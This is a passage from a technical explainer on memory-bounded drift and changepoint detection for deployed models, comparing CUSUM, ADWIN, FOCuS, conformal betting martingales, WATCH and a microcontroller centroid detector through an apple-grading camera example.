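CUSUM needs to store only one number, the running sum, because the engineer specifies the size of the change in advance. If the score has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on normal data and the engineer expects the mean to rise to μ, each score *x* adds μ(*x* − μ/2) to the sum. If CUSUM is designed for a shift of 1 but the true shift is 0.4, the sum falls by 0.1 per image on average. CUSUM is unlikely to catch a shift less than half as large as the assumed one.

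A moving window has a similar weakness. Romano, Eckley and colleagues (2021) simulated a window of 50 observations in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics*. It quickly detected a shift of 1 but missed a shift of 0.2. Summing over the whole history removes the need to choose a window, but old data dilute a recent change, as they do in DDM.

The thorough solution is to try every starting point and every size. Let S_*t* be the sum of the first *t* scores. If the change came after observation τ, the best estimate of its size is the average score since then, and the evidence for it at observation *n* is

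(S_*n* − S_τ)² / (2(*n* − τ)).

The detector raises an alarm when the largest of these values, over all τ, reaches a threshold. Computing this maximum directly requires storing one sum for every past observation. CUSUM's shortcut of keeping only the largest total does not work here, because the best starting point depends on the size of the change.

### ADWIN's compressed window

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) reduces the memory it needs by storing old data more coarsely than new data. Bifet and Gavaldà designed it in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (2007) so that users don't have to guess how fast the data will change. Its window grows while the data look stable and shrinks when they appear to change.

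The window consists of buckets. As *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing* explains, each bucket stores only the sum and the variance of its scores, and older buckets cover exponentially more scores. With at most five buckets of each size, the procedure for a new score is:

1. Put the score into a new bucket of size 1.
2. If there are now six buckets of that size, merge the two oldest into one of twice the size. Repeat this for the next size up if necessary.
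3. At each boundary between buckets, compare the average of the *n*₀ older scores with the average of the *n*₁ newer ones.
4. If the averages differ too much at any boundary, signal a change, drop the oldest bucket and test again.

For scores between 0 and 1, "too much" means a difference of at least

√( ln(4*n*/δ) / (2*m*) ), where 1/*m* = 1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁.

Here *n* is the length of the window, and δ caps the probability of a false cut at any one observation. The factor *n* inside the logarithm accounts for the detector testing many boundaries. The limit is stricter when either side of the boundary has few scores, because an average of few scores is noisy.

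A window of a million scores needs about 90 buckets. At two four-byte numbers per bucket, they take up about 720 bytes, compared with 4 megabytes for the scores themselves. Merging buckets preserves the total, but the detector can no longer split the window inside a merged bucket, so it can locate an old change only roughly.

ADWIN handles long histories much better than DDM. Suppose again that the error rate rises from 2% to 14%. Setting δ to 1 in 20,000 guarantees an ARL of about 10,000. The expected difference then reaches the limit about 770 apples after the change if 10,000 apples came before it, and about 870 after if a million did. DDM needs 230 apples after the shorter history and 2,300 after the longer one. ADWIN is slow after the shorter history because its limit allows for the largest variance that scores between 0 and 1 can have, and mistakes that occur 2% of the time vary far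 less. A limit based on the measured variance would shorten the delay.

After an alarm, ADWIN discards the old data that served as its baseline. If the haze builds up slowly, ADWIN may raise an alarm, drop the data from the clean lens and then treat hazy images as normal. A device should therefore record the alarm separately, because ADWIN may not raise another one even if the lens is still hazy.

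### FOCuS and the starting points it can discard

Romano and colleagues' FOCuS algorithm (Functional Online CuSUM) computes the exact maximum over all starting points and sizes of change, but stores only a few starting points. It discards the rest because they can never produce the maximum, whatever the size of the change.

The seven entropy scores from the CUSUM example were 0.3, −0.8, 1.1, 0.2, 1.9, 0.7 and 1.4. A rise of μ in the mean starting just after image 3 fits these scores better than one starting after image 2 only if image 3's score of 1.1 is below μ/2, so μ must be above 2.2. It fits better than one starting after image 4 only if image 4's score of 0.2 is above μ/2, so μ must be below 0.4. No μ meets both conditions, so starting after image 3 is never the best choice. As with CUSUM, later images cannot change this ranking, so the detector can permanently delete this starting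 point.

After image 7, three starting points remain:

| Change came after | Stored sum S_τ | Best for shifts of | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 2 | −0.5 | 0 to 1.3 | 2.81 |
| Image 4 | 0.8 | 1.3 to 2.6 | 2.67 |
| Image 6 | 3.4 | 2.6 to 2.8 | 0.98 |

The largest value, 2.81, nearly equals the 2.8 that CUSUM reached with an assumed shift of 1, because the best-fitting shift, 1.06, is close to 1. FOCuS reached 2.81 without an assumed shift.

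For each starting point, FOCuS stores τ, S_τ and the lower end of its range of shifts. When a new score arrives, FOCuS updates the overall sum and adds the present moment as a possible starting point. It then works backwards from the newest stored starting point, deleting each one whose total is no longer positive at the lower end of its range, and stops at the first whose total is still positive. A second list, with the signs reversed, covers falls in the mean. FOCuS adds each starting point once and deletes it at most once, so the average computation needed to update the list stays constant.

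In a plot of the running sum against time, the surviving starting points are corners of the curve's lower convex hull, the shape of a string pulled tight beneath it. A random walk has few such corners. Romano and colleagues used this to prove that the expected number of starting points stored after *T* observations without a change is at most ln(*T*) + 1 in each direction. This is less than 15 for a million observations and about 18 for a year of apple images. Even at eight bytes a number, the lists for both directions together take less than a kilobyte. The proof requires the noise to be independent and have a continuous distribution, but not necessarily a normal one.

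The bound applies to average memory use, and some streams need much more. If every score is higher than the one before, the detector never drops a starting point, so its list keeps growing. A steadily clouding lens pushes the scores this way, though noise normally hides most of the trend. Romano and colleagues suggest using an unusually long list as an additional alarm.

They also tested a version with a hard limit on memory. The engineer chooses a grid of shifts, and when the list is full, the algorithm deletes a starting point whose range contains no grid point. With ten grid points and an ARL of one million, the detection delays were almost the same as those of the exact algorithm. Ten separate CUSUMs on the same grid sometimes took much longer to detect a change when the true shift fell between grid points.

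Romano and colleagues also tested an outlier-resistant variant on records of processor use from Amazon servers, in which experts had marked the anomalies. It raised 7 false alarms, compared with 13 for Numenta HTM, a neural network that had previously done best on these records. It processed 3,000 observations in about 2 milliseconds, while HTM took 4 minutes. The scoring was lenient, since an alarm counted as correct if it came within 5% of the record's length before or after the anomaly. The logarithmic bound is unproven for this variant, although the variant's running time in simulations was consistent with the bound.

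FOCuS can also estimate the normal mean from the stream, with the same bound on storage. This is useful when reference data are scarce, but it makes some small changes undetectable. If the mean shifts by 0.03 standard deviations after 10,000 images, the shift adds at most 10,000 × 0.03² = 9 to the test statistic, however long the monitor keeps running. *focus and focus-cpt* (Romano, Ward and colleagues, 2026), a software guide to the algorithm, uses a threshold of 20 in its first example. This limit on the shift's contribution does not apply when the normal mean is already known.

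### Which changes need a growing memory

For a shift in the mean of one score, strictly constant memory is enough if the engineer can specify the smallest shift worth detecting. The acceptable false alarm rate helps set this minimum. At one false alarm a year, a shift of 0.01 standard deviations takes about four days to detect, but a shift of 0.001 takes more than a year, so a false alarm would probably come first. Thirteen CUSUMs, with assumed shifts that double from 0.001 to about 4 standard deviations, cover the useful range in one direction. When the true shift is one and a half times an assumed one, which is the worst case, the delay is about an eighth longer than with the right assumption. Running thirteen CUSUMs at once also requires a slightly higher threshold.

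A detector's memory has to grow slowly over time if it must search the whole history exactly, with no minimum shift size and no limit on how long ago the change may have happened. Such a search suits anytime false-alarm control, under which a monitor can gather evidence of ever smaller shifts indefinitely. In one dimension the extra memory is trivial. ADWIN with 130 buckets, about a kilobyte, can cover more than ten years of images at one per second, so an engineer can fix the number of buckets in advance without losing anything during the camera's life.

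Detecting changes in the shape of a distribution takes more memory. The FOCuS software can track, say, twenty quantiles of a score by recording whether each new score lies below each quantile. It runs a separate detector on each of these yes-or-no streams, so the memory is about twenty times as large but still grows only logarithmically.

Memory is hardest to limit when a change may affect many measurements in different ways. In their 2026 guide, Romano and colleagues say the expected number of starting points for an exact search in *d* dimensions grows with (ln *n*)^*d*. For five dimensions and a million observations, (ln *n*)^*d* is about 500,000, so the detector might save almost nothing by discarding starting points. For more than five dimensions, the software searches small overlapping groups of measurements instead, which only approximates the exact search.

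A competing method, ocd, uses a fixed grid of shifts for each measurement, so its memory does not grow with the length of the stream. Romano and colleagues' 2021 paper compared it with separate FOCuS detectors on 100 simulated streams, with an ARL of 5,000 for both. When all 100 means shifted, with a combined size of 1, and the normal means were known, ocd detected the change after 64 observations on average and FOCuS after 130. When ocd had to estimate the normal means from 500 training observations, it took 676 observations, compared with 190 for FOCuS, which estimated them as it ran. Errors in a baseline estimated from so little data slowed ocd far more than its fixed memory did.

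## Betting against a classifier's confidence scores

An engineer setting up CUSUM has to know how scores are distributed in normal operation, and the usual threshold only limits the average rate of false alarms. Tests based on betting can work without that distribution, and they limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. An imaginary gambler bets that the data have changed, and the monitor raises an alarm when the gambler's wealth passes a set threshold. One version fits in a few kilobytes of memory, but the published form of the version that reacts fastest to late changes needs more memory than any small device has.

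### Fair bets and Ville's inequality

Suppose for now that the engineer knows how the apple camera's entropy scores are distributed while the lens is clean. The monitor can then convert each new score into *p*, the share of clean-lens images that would score lower. For clean-lens images, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5.

The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Before each image, she chooses a stake η between −2 and 2, and the image then multiplies her wealth by

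1 + η(*p* − 0.5).

A positive stake pays off when entropy is unusually high and a negative one when it is unusually low. The factor averages exactly 1 on clean images, whatever the stake, so the bet is fair. It is also never negative, so she cannot fall into debt. With η = 1, four images might go like this:

| Image | *p* | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.12 |
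| 3 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1.45 | 2.11 |

The gambler has doubled her money, which is weak evidence of haze. Statisticians call her wealth a test martingale. To keep the chance of a false alarm at or below α, the monitor raises an alarm when her wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. If haze raises the entropy by one standard deviation, *p* averages 0.76, and a gambler who keeps η at 1 reaches 20 after about 14 hazy images.

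By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α on unchanged data is at most α. Suppose α is 5% and the gambler stops playing as soon as she has 20. No stopping rule can make fair bets profitable, so her expected wealth is still at most 1, however long she plays. If she reached 20 with a probability of more than 5%, those cases alone would bring her expected wealth above 1.

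The logarithm of the gambler's wealth is a running sum, as in CUSUM. It never resets, because the gambler cannot replenish her initial stake, whereas CUSUM can restart any number of times.

### Ranks instead of a known distribution

In practice nobody knows the exact distribution of the clean scores, so a conformal test martingale uses ranks instead. The monitor keeps a pool of all scores so far and computes *p* for each new score from its rank in that pool. If the new score is higher than eight of the nine earlier ones, the monitor draws *p* at random between 0.8 and 0.9.

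This works if the scores are exchangeable, which means that every order of arrival is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from one distribution. If the scores are exchangeable, the newest one is equally likely to take any rank, whatever the earlier ranks were. The *p* values are therefore independent and uniform, just as they are when the distribution is known, and the same bets are fair. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves the 1/α guarantee for a family of betting functions that includes linear bets like the one above.

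The method doesn't need labels or a model of the scores, but it has to store every score to rank the next one, so its storage never stops growing. For the apple camera, it grows by the 126 megabytes a year calculated earlier.

### When changed data enter the pool

The growing pool also weakens the test. Once the lens is hazy, scores from hazy images enter the pool, so later scores from hazy images no longer rank high in it. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, call this test-time contamination. In their simulation, the average *p* jumps after the change and then falls back towards 0.5.

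The size of the effect is easy to work out for haze of one standard deviation. If the pool holds *N* clean scores and *k* hazy ones, the next hazy score has an average *p* of

0.5 + 0.26 · *N*/(*N* + *k*).

With 1,000 clean scores, this starts at 0.76, falls to 0.63 after 1,000 hazy images and to 0.53 after 9,000.

The evidence from a lasting change is therefore limited. When *p* averages 0.5 + *d* for a small *d*, the best linear bet adds about 6*d*² per image to the log-wealth. Over an endless hazy stream, this totals roughly 6*d*²*N*, where *d* is the value just after the change and *N* is the number of clean images before it. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations after 500 clean images, the total is 2.4, but an alarm at α = 5% requires ln 20 = 3.0, so in some runs the alarm would never come. Shaer and colleagues point out that no general theorem guarantees that a conformal test martingale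 eventually detects a shift.

Podkopaev and Ramdas ran 50 conformal test martingales on their two-class example, in which the class proportions change. When the change was present from the first observation, the wealth did not grow, because data that all come from the changed distribution are still exchangeable. When the change came a little later, only a small fraction of the runs detected it, even though it lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

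### A fixed reference sample and a penalty

Shaer and colleagues keep the changed data out of the pool by collecting *n* reference scores before monitoring begins and ranking each new score only against these. Here *p̂* is the share of reference scores no higher than the new one.

Ranking against a fixed sample introduces an error, because any finite sample is slightly unrepresentative. With 1,000 reference scores, the average *p̂* of clean images typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.009. This error is the same for every image, so a gambler can learn its direction and bet on it. She then gains roughly 0.0005 in log-wealth per image, and her wealth reaches 20 after about 6,000 clean images, or 100 minutes. Shaer and colleagues confirmed in simulations that this naive version raises too many false alarms, especially with small reference samples.

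Their remedy is to charge the gambler for every bet. The wealth is now multiplied by

1 + η(*p̂* − 0.5) − |η|ε,

where ε is the largest error that the reference sample is likely to have. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result about samples, gives ε = √(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*)), where δ is the chance that the true error is larger. For *n* = 1,000 and δ = 5%, ε is 0.043. The gambler can now profit only if *p̂* moves away from 0.5 by more than the reference sample's own error could explain.

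The guarantee covers both sources of error, so if α and δ are both 5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 9.75%. The limit is 5% only if the reference sample is accurate to within ε.

Because of the charge, the test also misses small shifts, however long they last. If the scores are normally distributed, it misses every shift smaller than about 0.15 standard deviations with a reference sample of 1,000, and every shift smaller than about half a standard deviation with a sample of 100. Halving ε requires four times as many reference scores. The test also misses a change that makes scores more erratic in both directions, because *p̂* still averages 0.5.

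This detector has bounded memory because it stores only the reference scores, the current wealth and a few numbers from the algorithm that chooses the stake. With 1,000 scores of four bytes each, this takes a little over 4 kilobytes, and finding a rank in the sorted list takes about ten comparisons. The device could keep only every tenth reference score if the engineer added 0.01 to ε to cover the lost precision.

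### Restarting the bets at every image

A lens usually stays clean for months before it clouds over. Until then, every bet costs money because clean images cannot repay the charge. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, prove that if a gambler always uses the same stake, the expected delay in detecting a change grows in proportion to *t*₀, the number of clean observations before the change. In the apple example, if the reference sample of 1,000 happens to have no bias, detecting a one-standard-deviation haze that appears after 10,000 clean images would take at least 1,900 more images on average.

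Shaer and colleagues' gambler does better than this because she learns her stake as she goes. They also set small stakes to zero, which prevents most of the loss. But learning from a long clean history can delay detection. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the gambler had lost little money by the time of the change, and most of the delay arose because her stake then took many observations to move away from zero.

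Liu and colleagues' solution is to divide the starting wealth of 1 among an endless line of gamblers. Gambler number *s* receives the share

π_*s* = ln 2 · (1/ln(*s* + 1) − 1/ln(*s* + 2)),

and keeps it in cash until observation *s*, when she starts betting. The shares add up to exactly 1. Whenever the change comes, one gambler starts immediately after it, with her money untouched and no clean history to unlearn. Since all the gamblers together start with 1, Ville's inequality applies to their total wealth. An e-detector also starts a new bet at every observation, but gives each one a fresh unit of wealth, which is why it controls only the ARL.

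Each gambler also needs a way to choose her stake. Liu and colleagues treat this as splitting an investment among cash, a bet on higher scores and a bet on lower scores. They use Thomas Cover's universal portfolio, which averages over all fixed splits and gives more weight to those that would have earned more so far. After *k* observations, it has at least 1/(2*k* + 1) of the wealth that the best fixed split would have produced. The user sets only α and δ, whereas the older method also needs a smoothing constant, a range for the stake, a cut-off for small stakes and a warm-up period.

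A gambler who starts late receives very little money. One who begins after 4,000 clean observations gets about one part in 400,000, so to reach 20 on her own she has to multiply her share by about 8 million. But wealth grows exponentially after a change, so the extra delay depends only on the logarithm of that factor. For the share π_*s*, the logarithm is about ln *t*₀ plus a much smaller term, 2 ln ln *t*₀.

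### Why the delay has to grow

Lorden's bound on the detection delay under ARL control does not depend on when the change happens. Liu and colleagues prove that anytime control always adds a delay that does, even for a detector that knows the distributions before and after the change exactly.

The proof divides observations *t* to 2*t* into windows of *d* each. On clean data, the chances that the false alarm falls in each window add up to at most α. With 1,000 windows and α = 5%, at least one window has a chance of 0.005% or less. Suppose the lens clouds over at the start of that window and the detector should catch it within *d* images at least half the time. Those *d* images have to raise the chance of an alarm from 0.005% to 50%, which requires *d* times the KL divergence to be at least 4.3. For haze of one standard deviation, *d* must be at least 9.

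A later *t* gives more windows, so the lowest chance of a false alarm in any one window is even smaller. The required *d* therefore grows with ln *t*. A detector can still catch changes quickly at a few chosen times, but there is always some time between *t* and 2*t* when it would be slow to catch a change.

The theorem establishes how the delay grows but gives little information about its actual length. For a one-standard-deviation shift after 4,000 observations, the leading term of the lower bound is about 5 observations, while Liu and colleagues' upper bound for their detector is nearly 16,000. The measured median delay was 54, so a noticeably faster detector may still be possible.

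### Measured delays

Liu and colleagues compared their detector with Shaer and colleagues' version, which has a single learned stake, and with the standard conformal test martingale, which has a growing pool. In the simulations, the clean scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean then either jumps by 1 or rises by 0.015 per observation. The second benchmark uses ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs altered with artificial noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage at five levels of severity. A pretrained image classifier produced the entropy scores, first for clean photographs and then for photographs altered at the most severe level. The table gives the median delay for α = 5% and 1,000 reference scores, or 2,000 for the slow rise.

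| Data | Observations before the change | Restarted bets | Single learned stake | Growing pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated jump | 0 | 22 | 24 | 31 |
| Simulated jump | 600 | 48 | 73 | 84 |
| Simulated jump | 4,000 | 54 | 216 | 227 |
| Simulated slow rise | 4,000 | 88 | 179 | 197 |
| ImageNet-C | 0 | 17 | 67 | 75 |
| ImageNet-C | 1,000 | 42 | 85 | 78 |
| ImageNet-C | 8,000 | 51 | 245 | 264 |

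Restarting makes little difference when the change is present from the start. In that case, the gap on ImageNet-C arises mostly because the two older methods place no bets on the first 50 images. Restarting helps when the change comes late. After 8,000 clean photographs, the new detector caught 82% of the changes within 100 images, while the other two caught none that quickly.

For the simulated jump, the single learned stake's detection delay grew by about 43 observations for every 1,000 clean ones. The new detector's delay grew by 3.8 observations each time *t*₀ increased by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). If both trends continued for a year of apple images, the older method would then take 16 days to detect the haze, and the new one about 90 seconds. These exact figures are unreliable because they extrapolate from 4,000 observations to 31.5 million, but the large difference between them is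 credible.

A fixed reference sample is a disadvantage when it contains only 100 photographs. When the change came after 8,000 clean photographs, the restarted bets failed to detect 8% of changes within the next 2,000 images, and the single learned stake missed 9%. The growing pool missed none, because it had added thousands of clean scores to its small initial sample and its bets include no penalty. The conditional tests performed worst on photographs whose brightness had changed, because the shift in entropy was smaller than ε.

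On 300 streams of 8,500 to 12,400 clean photographs each, the restarted bets raised one false alarm and the single learned stake raised none. The benchmark uses a score similar to the apple camera's, but its damage is sudden and severe. The slow rise in the simulations is more like dust building up, although even there the mean moves by a full standard deviation in 67 observations.

### The memory that restarting uses

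The exact version of Liu and colleagues' detector cannot run on a small device. Averaging over every possible split for every starting time requires a polynomial with *t*(*t* + 1)/2 coefficients after *t* observations, so memory use grows with the square of the stream's length. At 12,000 observations, just over three hours of apples, the direct program had used 242 seconds of computing time and 0.8 gibibytes of memory. A second program, which uses fast Fourier transforms, took 43 seconds but needed 7.8 gibibytes. On a computer with 32 gibibytes of memory, this second program can process about 20,000 observations.

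For a year of apple images, the direct method would need about 4 petabytes, more than 800 times the space the uncompressed images take up. The detector completely fails to meet the definition of bounded memory, although it stores only the history of one score.

Liu and colleagues do not offer a version with bounded memory. However, they note that errors in computing the stakes can delay detection but cannot break the false-alarm guarantee as long as the stakes stay within the allowed range, so an engineer can approximate them.

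A simple candidate would replace the universal portfolio with ten fixed stakes, such as five sizes in each direction. The monitor would keep one wealth *W* for each stake and update it at observation *t* by

*W* ← (*W* + π_*t*/10) · *b*,

where *b* is the factor that this stake earns, including the charge. The ten wealths and the remaining cash still add up to the wealth of a gambler who places no favourable bets, so Ville's inequality holds. Spreading the money over ten stakes costs at most a factor of ten, while the universal portfolio can lose a factor of about 100 in 50 observations. The delay would still grow with ln *t*₀ for any change that suits one of the stakes. Apart from the reference scores, the monitor would need ten numbers and a counter. Liu and colleagues did not test such a scheme, so its actual delay is unknown.

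*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a package that comes close to this idea, with a "restart-mixture" martingale that processes one *p* value at a time. Its plots show the alarm at a threshold of 1,000 (α = 0.1%) but do not measure delays. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) studies CUSUM-type alarms on conformal *p* values, an option for users who can accept occasional false alarms.

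### Ignoring shifts that the model can handle

All of these tests raise an alarm for any sufficiently large change in the scores, whether or not it does harm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces a monitor that adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm for other changes. Its example is a model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. An increase in young patients is harmless, since the model has plenty of data on them and their risk is easy to predict. Patients much older than any in the training data are a problem, and so is a new microbe that is especially dangerous to children.

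WATCH runs two martingales. The first ranks only the inputs, so it responds to a change in patients' ages. The second ranks the model's errors, which requires knowing each patient's outcome. When the first martingale detects a change, the second starts reweighting its labelled reference patients so that their ages match those of new patients.

Suppose that half the reference patients are young and that the model's errors on them are always smaller than its errors on older patients. If 80% of new patients are young, the new errors have an average rank of 0.35, and a gambler would make a lot of money even though the model is working well. If each young reference patient instead counts 1.6 times and each older one 0.4 times, the average rank returns to 0.5 and the gambler can no longer expect to profit.

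Reweighting cannot help when the new patients are older than everyone in the reference data, because there is nobody their age to give more weight to. It also fails when the microbe changes the risk at a given age. In both cases the second martingale grows and WATCH raises an alarm. If the first martingale has stayed low, WATCH attributes the alarm to a change in P(Y|X).

WATCH responded as intended in all three cases, averaged over 20 simulated runs of each. Prinster and colleagues also report that it performed better than competing methods on real datasets. The theory is less settled, since earlier versions of the paper left out an assumption needed for the false-alarm guarantee, and they had to correct the omission. The monitor has to keep the reference patients' inputs as well as their errors, and estimate how the two populations differ. If that estimate is wrong, a harmless shift can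 still look harmful.

### Betting on the error rate

A monitor that receives labels can also bet directly that the model has become too inaccurate. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, do this for any loss *z* between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The user sets a tolerance *r* for the average loss, and each labelled observation multiplies the wealth by

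1 + λ(*z* − *r*),

where the stake λ is zero or positive and depends only on earlier observations. As long as the expected loss stays at or below *r*, the wealth cannot grow on average. The inputs may change in any way in the meantime, and the test needs neither exchangeable data nor a reference sample.

If the tolerance in the apple plant is 5% and the stake is 2, each mistake multiplies the wealth by 2.9 and each correct grade multiplies it by 0.9. If the buyer's new definition of a bruise raises the error rate to 14% just as monitoring begins, the wealth reaches 20 after about 51 labelled apples, which takes 85 minutes if a worker checks every hundredth apple. The monitor stores only the wealth and the stake.

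Timans and colleagues run one such test for each possible decision threshold, such as the score above which a model flags an outlier. They stop counting a threshold as reliable when its test's wealth reaches the alarm level, and if no reliable thresholds remain, the model needs a larger repair. They applied the method to outlier detection and to models that output sets of possible answers, using real data that included natural changes over time. The false-alarm guarantee covers each threshold separately, so the chance of wrongly rejecting at least one is higher when there are many.

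Late changes are a problem here too. If the model first grades 1,000 labelled apples with an error rate of 2%, a gambler with a fixed stake loses so much that she needs about 1,400 more apples after the change to win it back. A stake that shrinks during the good period would lose less. Restarting a few fixed stakes at every labelled apple, as in the ten-stake scheme, would avoid most of the loss but would require storing a few more numbers.

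## A drift detector on a microcontroller with 264 kB of memory

The detectors described so far reduce each observation to a single score. A group at Keio University in Japan built one that instead tracks the average of the inputs, and ran it on a Raspberry Pi Pico, a four-dollar board with 264 kB of memory. Yamada and Matsutani (2023) introduced the method in *A Sequential Concept Drift Detection Method for On-Device Learning*. Sunaga, Yamada and Matsutani (2024) tested it on more data in *A Sequential Approach to Detect Drifts and Retrain Neural Networks*.

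### Two centroids per class

A centroid is the feature-by-feature average of a group of inputs. For the apple camera, the features would have to be internal activations, say 128 of them, because a single centroid of full colour images would take 602 kB.

Before deployment, the engineer computes a trained centroid *t* for each class and freezes it. The detector also keeps a running centroid *r* for each class. When the model assigns a new input *x* to class *c*, the detector updates that class's running centroid and its count *n*:

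*r*_c ← (*n*_c *r*_c + *x*) / (*n*_c + 1), *n*_c ← *n*_c + 1.

The drift rate *d* adds up how far the running centroids have moved, over all classes *c* and features *j*:

*d* = Σ_c Σ_j |*r*_cj − *t*_cj|.

The Keio classifier consists of one small autoencoder per class, and it predicts the class whose autoencoder rebuilds the input best. The error of that autoencoder decides when the detector looks for drift:

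1. Normally the detector reads only the error. If the error exceeds a set level, the detector opens a window.
2. The next W inputs update the running centroids and *d*.
3. At the end of the window, the detector raises an alarm if *d* has reached a threshold θ. Otherwise it closes the window and waits for the next large error.

A leaf on the lens can open a window, but the ordinary images that follow barely move the centroids. A change that makes images easier to rebuild, as haze might, may never open a window.

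The engineer measures how far each training input lies from the centroid of its predicted class and sets the threshold θ to the mean of these distances plus one standard deviation. The detector therefore compares how far an average has moved with how far single inputs lie from their centroid, which is usually much larger. With 128 independent, normally distributed features, each with a standard deviation of 1, a typical input lies 102 from its centroid and θ is about 109. If every feature of one class shifts by 0.8, *d* levels off at about 102, which is below θ, and the detector never raises an alarm. If every feature shifts by 1 and the running centroid starts out with 100 training inputs, the detector raises an alarm after about 570 shifted inputs.

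If ten classes shift by 1 together, about ten inputs per class are enough to detect the shift, because *d* grows with the number of classes and θ does not. The threshold is also not tied to the ARL, so an engineer cannot set it to give one false alarm a year.

Old inputs slow the running centroid just as they slow DDM. Both Keio papers mention giving newer inputs more weight, which would help.

### Retraining without labels

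After an alarm, the device retrains the classifier on new inputs, one at a time:

1. It picks starting centroids that lie as far apart as possible, one per class.
2. It assigns each further input to the nearest centroid and averages it in.
3. It trains the autoencoder that belongs to the nearest centroid.
4. It lets the partly retrained classifier choose which autoencoder to train.

The learning method, OS-ELM, updates a network with a single hidden layer after each input, so the device doesn't need to store training data. It doesn't need labels either, which is convenient but risky because no step checks whether a cluster consists of sound or bruised apples. If the buyer has changed the definition of a bruise, retraining on images alone cannot recover the new definition.

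### Accuracy and delay

The Keio group compared the detector with two methods that collect a batch of inputs before testing for drift. Quant Tree sorts the batch into a histogram whose size does not depend on the number of features. SPLL groups the inputs into clusters and calculates how likely the batch is under a mixture of normal distributions.

Yamada and Matsutani used network traffic records with 38 features. The distribution of the data changes at record 8,333. All the methods in the table used the same type of classifier.

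| Method | Accuracy | Delay (records) |
|---|---|---|
| Quant Tree, batches of 480 | 96.8% | 296 |
| SPLL, batches of 480 | 96.3% | 296 |
| Centroids, window of 100 | 96.0% | 843 |
| Centroids, window of 250 | 95.5% | 993 |
| Centroids, window of 1,000 | 92.5% | 1,263 |
| No detector | 83.5% | – |
| Retraining on every record | 65.7% | – |

With the shortest window, the centroid detector is almost as accurate as the batch methods but takes nearly three times as long to detect drift. Its delay is 843 records, or more than eight windows. Yamada and Matsutani attribute the delay to the centroids moving only a short distance compared with the threshold, and they suggest tuning the threshold by hand.

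The second paper reports the opposite ranking for speed. Sunaga and colleagues trained on normal traffic and one type of attack, then switched to another type. Their centroid detector needed fewer records to detect the switch than either batch method, but its accuracy was 0.8 percentage points below Quant Tree's and 0.9 below SPLL's. On vibration spectra of cooling fans, recorded first in a silent room and then near a noisy ventilation fan, it was again faster, and its accuracy was 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than the batch methods'. Compared with the same classifier without a detector, accuracy was 25.4 points higher on the traffic and 33.6 points higher on the fans. Retraining after a change clearly helps on these data, but which detector is fastest depends on the dataset and the settings.

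Window size matters most for temporary disturbances. In another fan test by Yamada and Matsutani, vibrations from a damaged fan replaced the normal ones for 50 observations. With a window of 10, the detector raised an alarm after 22 observations. With a window of 50, it raised one after 62, so the device would have started retraining for a disturbance that had ended 12 observations earlier. With a window of 150, it raised no alarm.

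Neither paper measures a false-alarm rate. The fan tests contain only 120 or 400 observations before the change, far too few to estimate how often the alarm would go off in a year.

### Where the memory savings come from

For ten classes with 128 four-byte features, the two sets of centroids take up

2 × 10 × 128 × 4 = 10,240 bytes,

or about 10 kB. A buffer of 1,000 inputs would take 512 kB. Even with nothing else in memory, the Pico could hold only about 515 inputs.

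The classifier needs more memory than the detector. Ten autoencoders with 22 hidden nodes each, the number in the Keio experiments, would need about 140 kB if they shared their fixed input weights. Everything would still fit in 264 kB, with little to spare.

The published memory savings of 88.9% to 96.4% are relative to the two batch methods, Quant Tree and SPLL. On the fan data, the centroid program used 69 kB, compared with 619 kB for Quant Tree and 1,933 kB for SPLL. Each batch contained 235 spectra of 511 numbers, which alone fill 480 kB at four bytes per number. A smaller batch would therefore narrow the gap, but would probably make the test less reliable.

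In the later test, on 1,600 spectra, the method took 45.0% less time than Quant Tree and 87.6% less than SPLL, but 58.2% more than running no detector. In the earlier paper, with 700 spectra, it took only 1.3% less time than Quant Tree, so the 45.0% saving may not carry over to other data.

All of these comparisons ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, which has 4 GB of memory, about 15,000 times as much as the Pico. On the Pico itself, the group timed only its own method. Predicting a class took 149 milliseconds per spectrum and computing the drift rate took another 11, so the detector added about 7% to the prediction time. A retraining step took up to 167 milliseconds. The board could handle about six spectra a second, enough for one apple per second if another chip supplied the activations.

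### Changes that leave the centroids in place

Suppose two lamps light the apples, and the detector measures how bright the left and right halves of each image are relative to their usual levels. Normally both halves brighten and dim together as the supply voltage varies. The table shows two ways this pattern could change.

| | Typical inputs | Centroid | Standard deviation of each half | Correlation |
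|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 1 | +1 |
| Unstable voltage | (3, 3) and (−3, −3) | (0, 0) | 3 | +1 |
| Loose connection | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | −1 |

The centroid is the same in all three rows, so *d* stays near zero. The autoencoder would probably reconstruct the unfamiliar images badly and open one window after another, but each would close without an alarm.

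Storing a trained and a running variance for every feature would reveal the unstable voltage and take another 10 kB. The loose connection doesn't change the variances, so detecting it requires the covariance between the two halves. With 128 features, a covariance matrix has 8,256 distinct entries, which take up 33 kB. One matrix for each of ten classes would need 330 kB, more than the Pico has, although a single matrix shared by all classes would fit. The number of entries grows with the square of the number of features, so the problem quickly gets worse for larger models.

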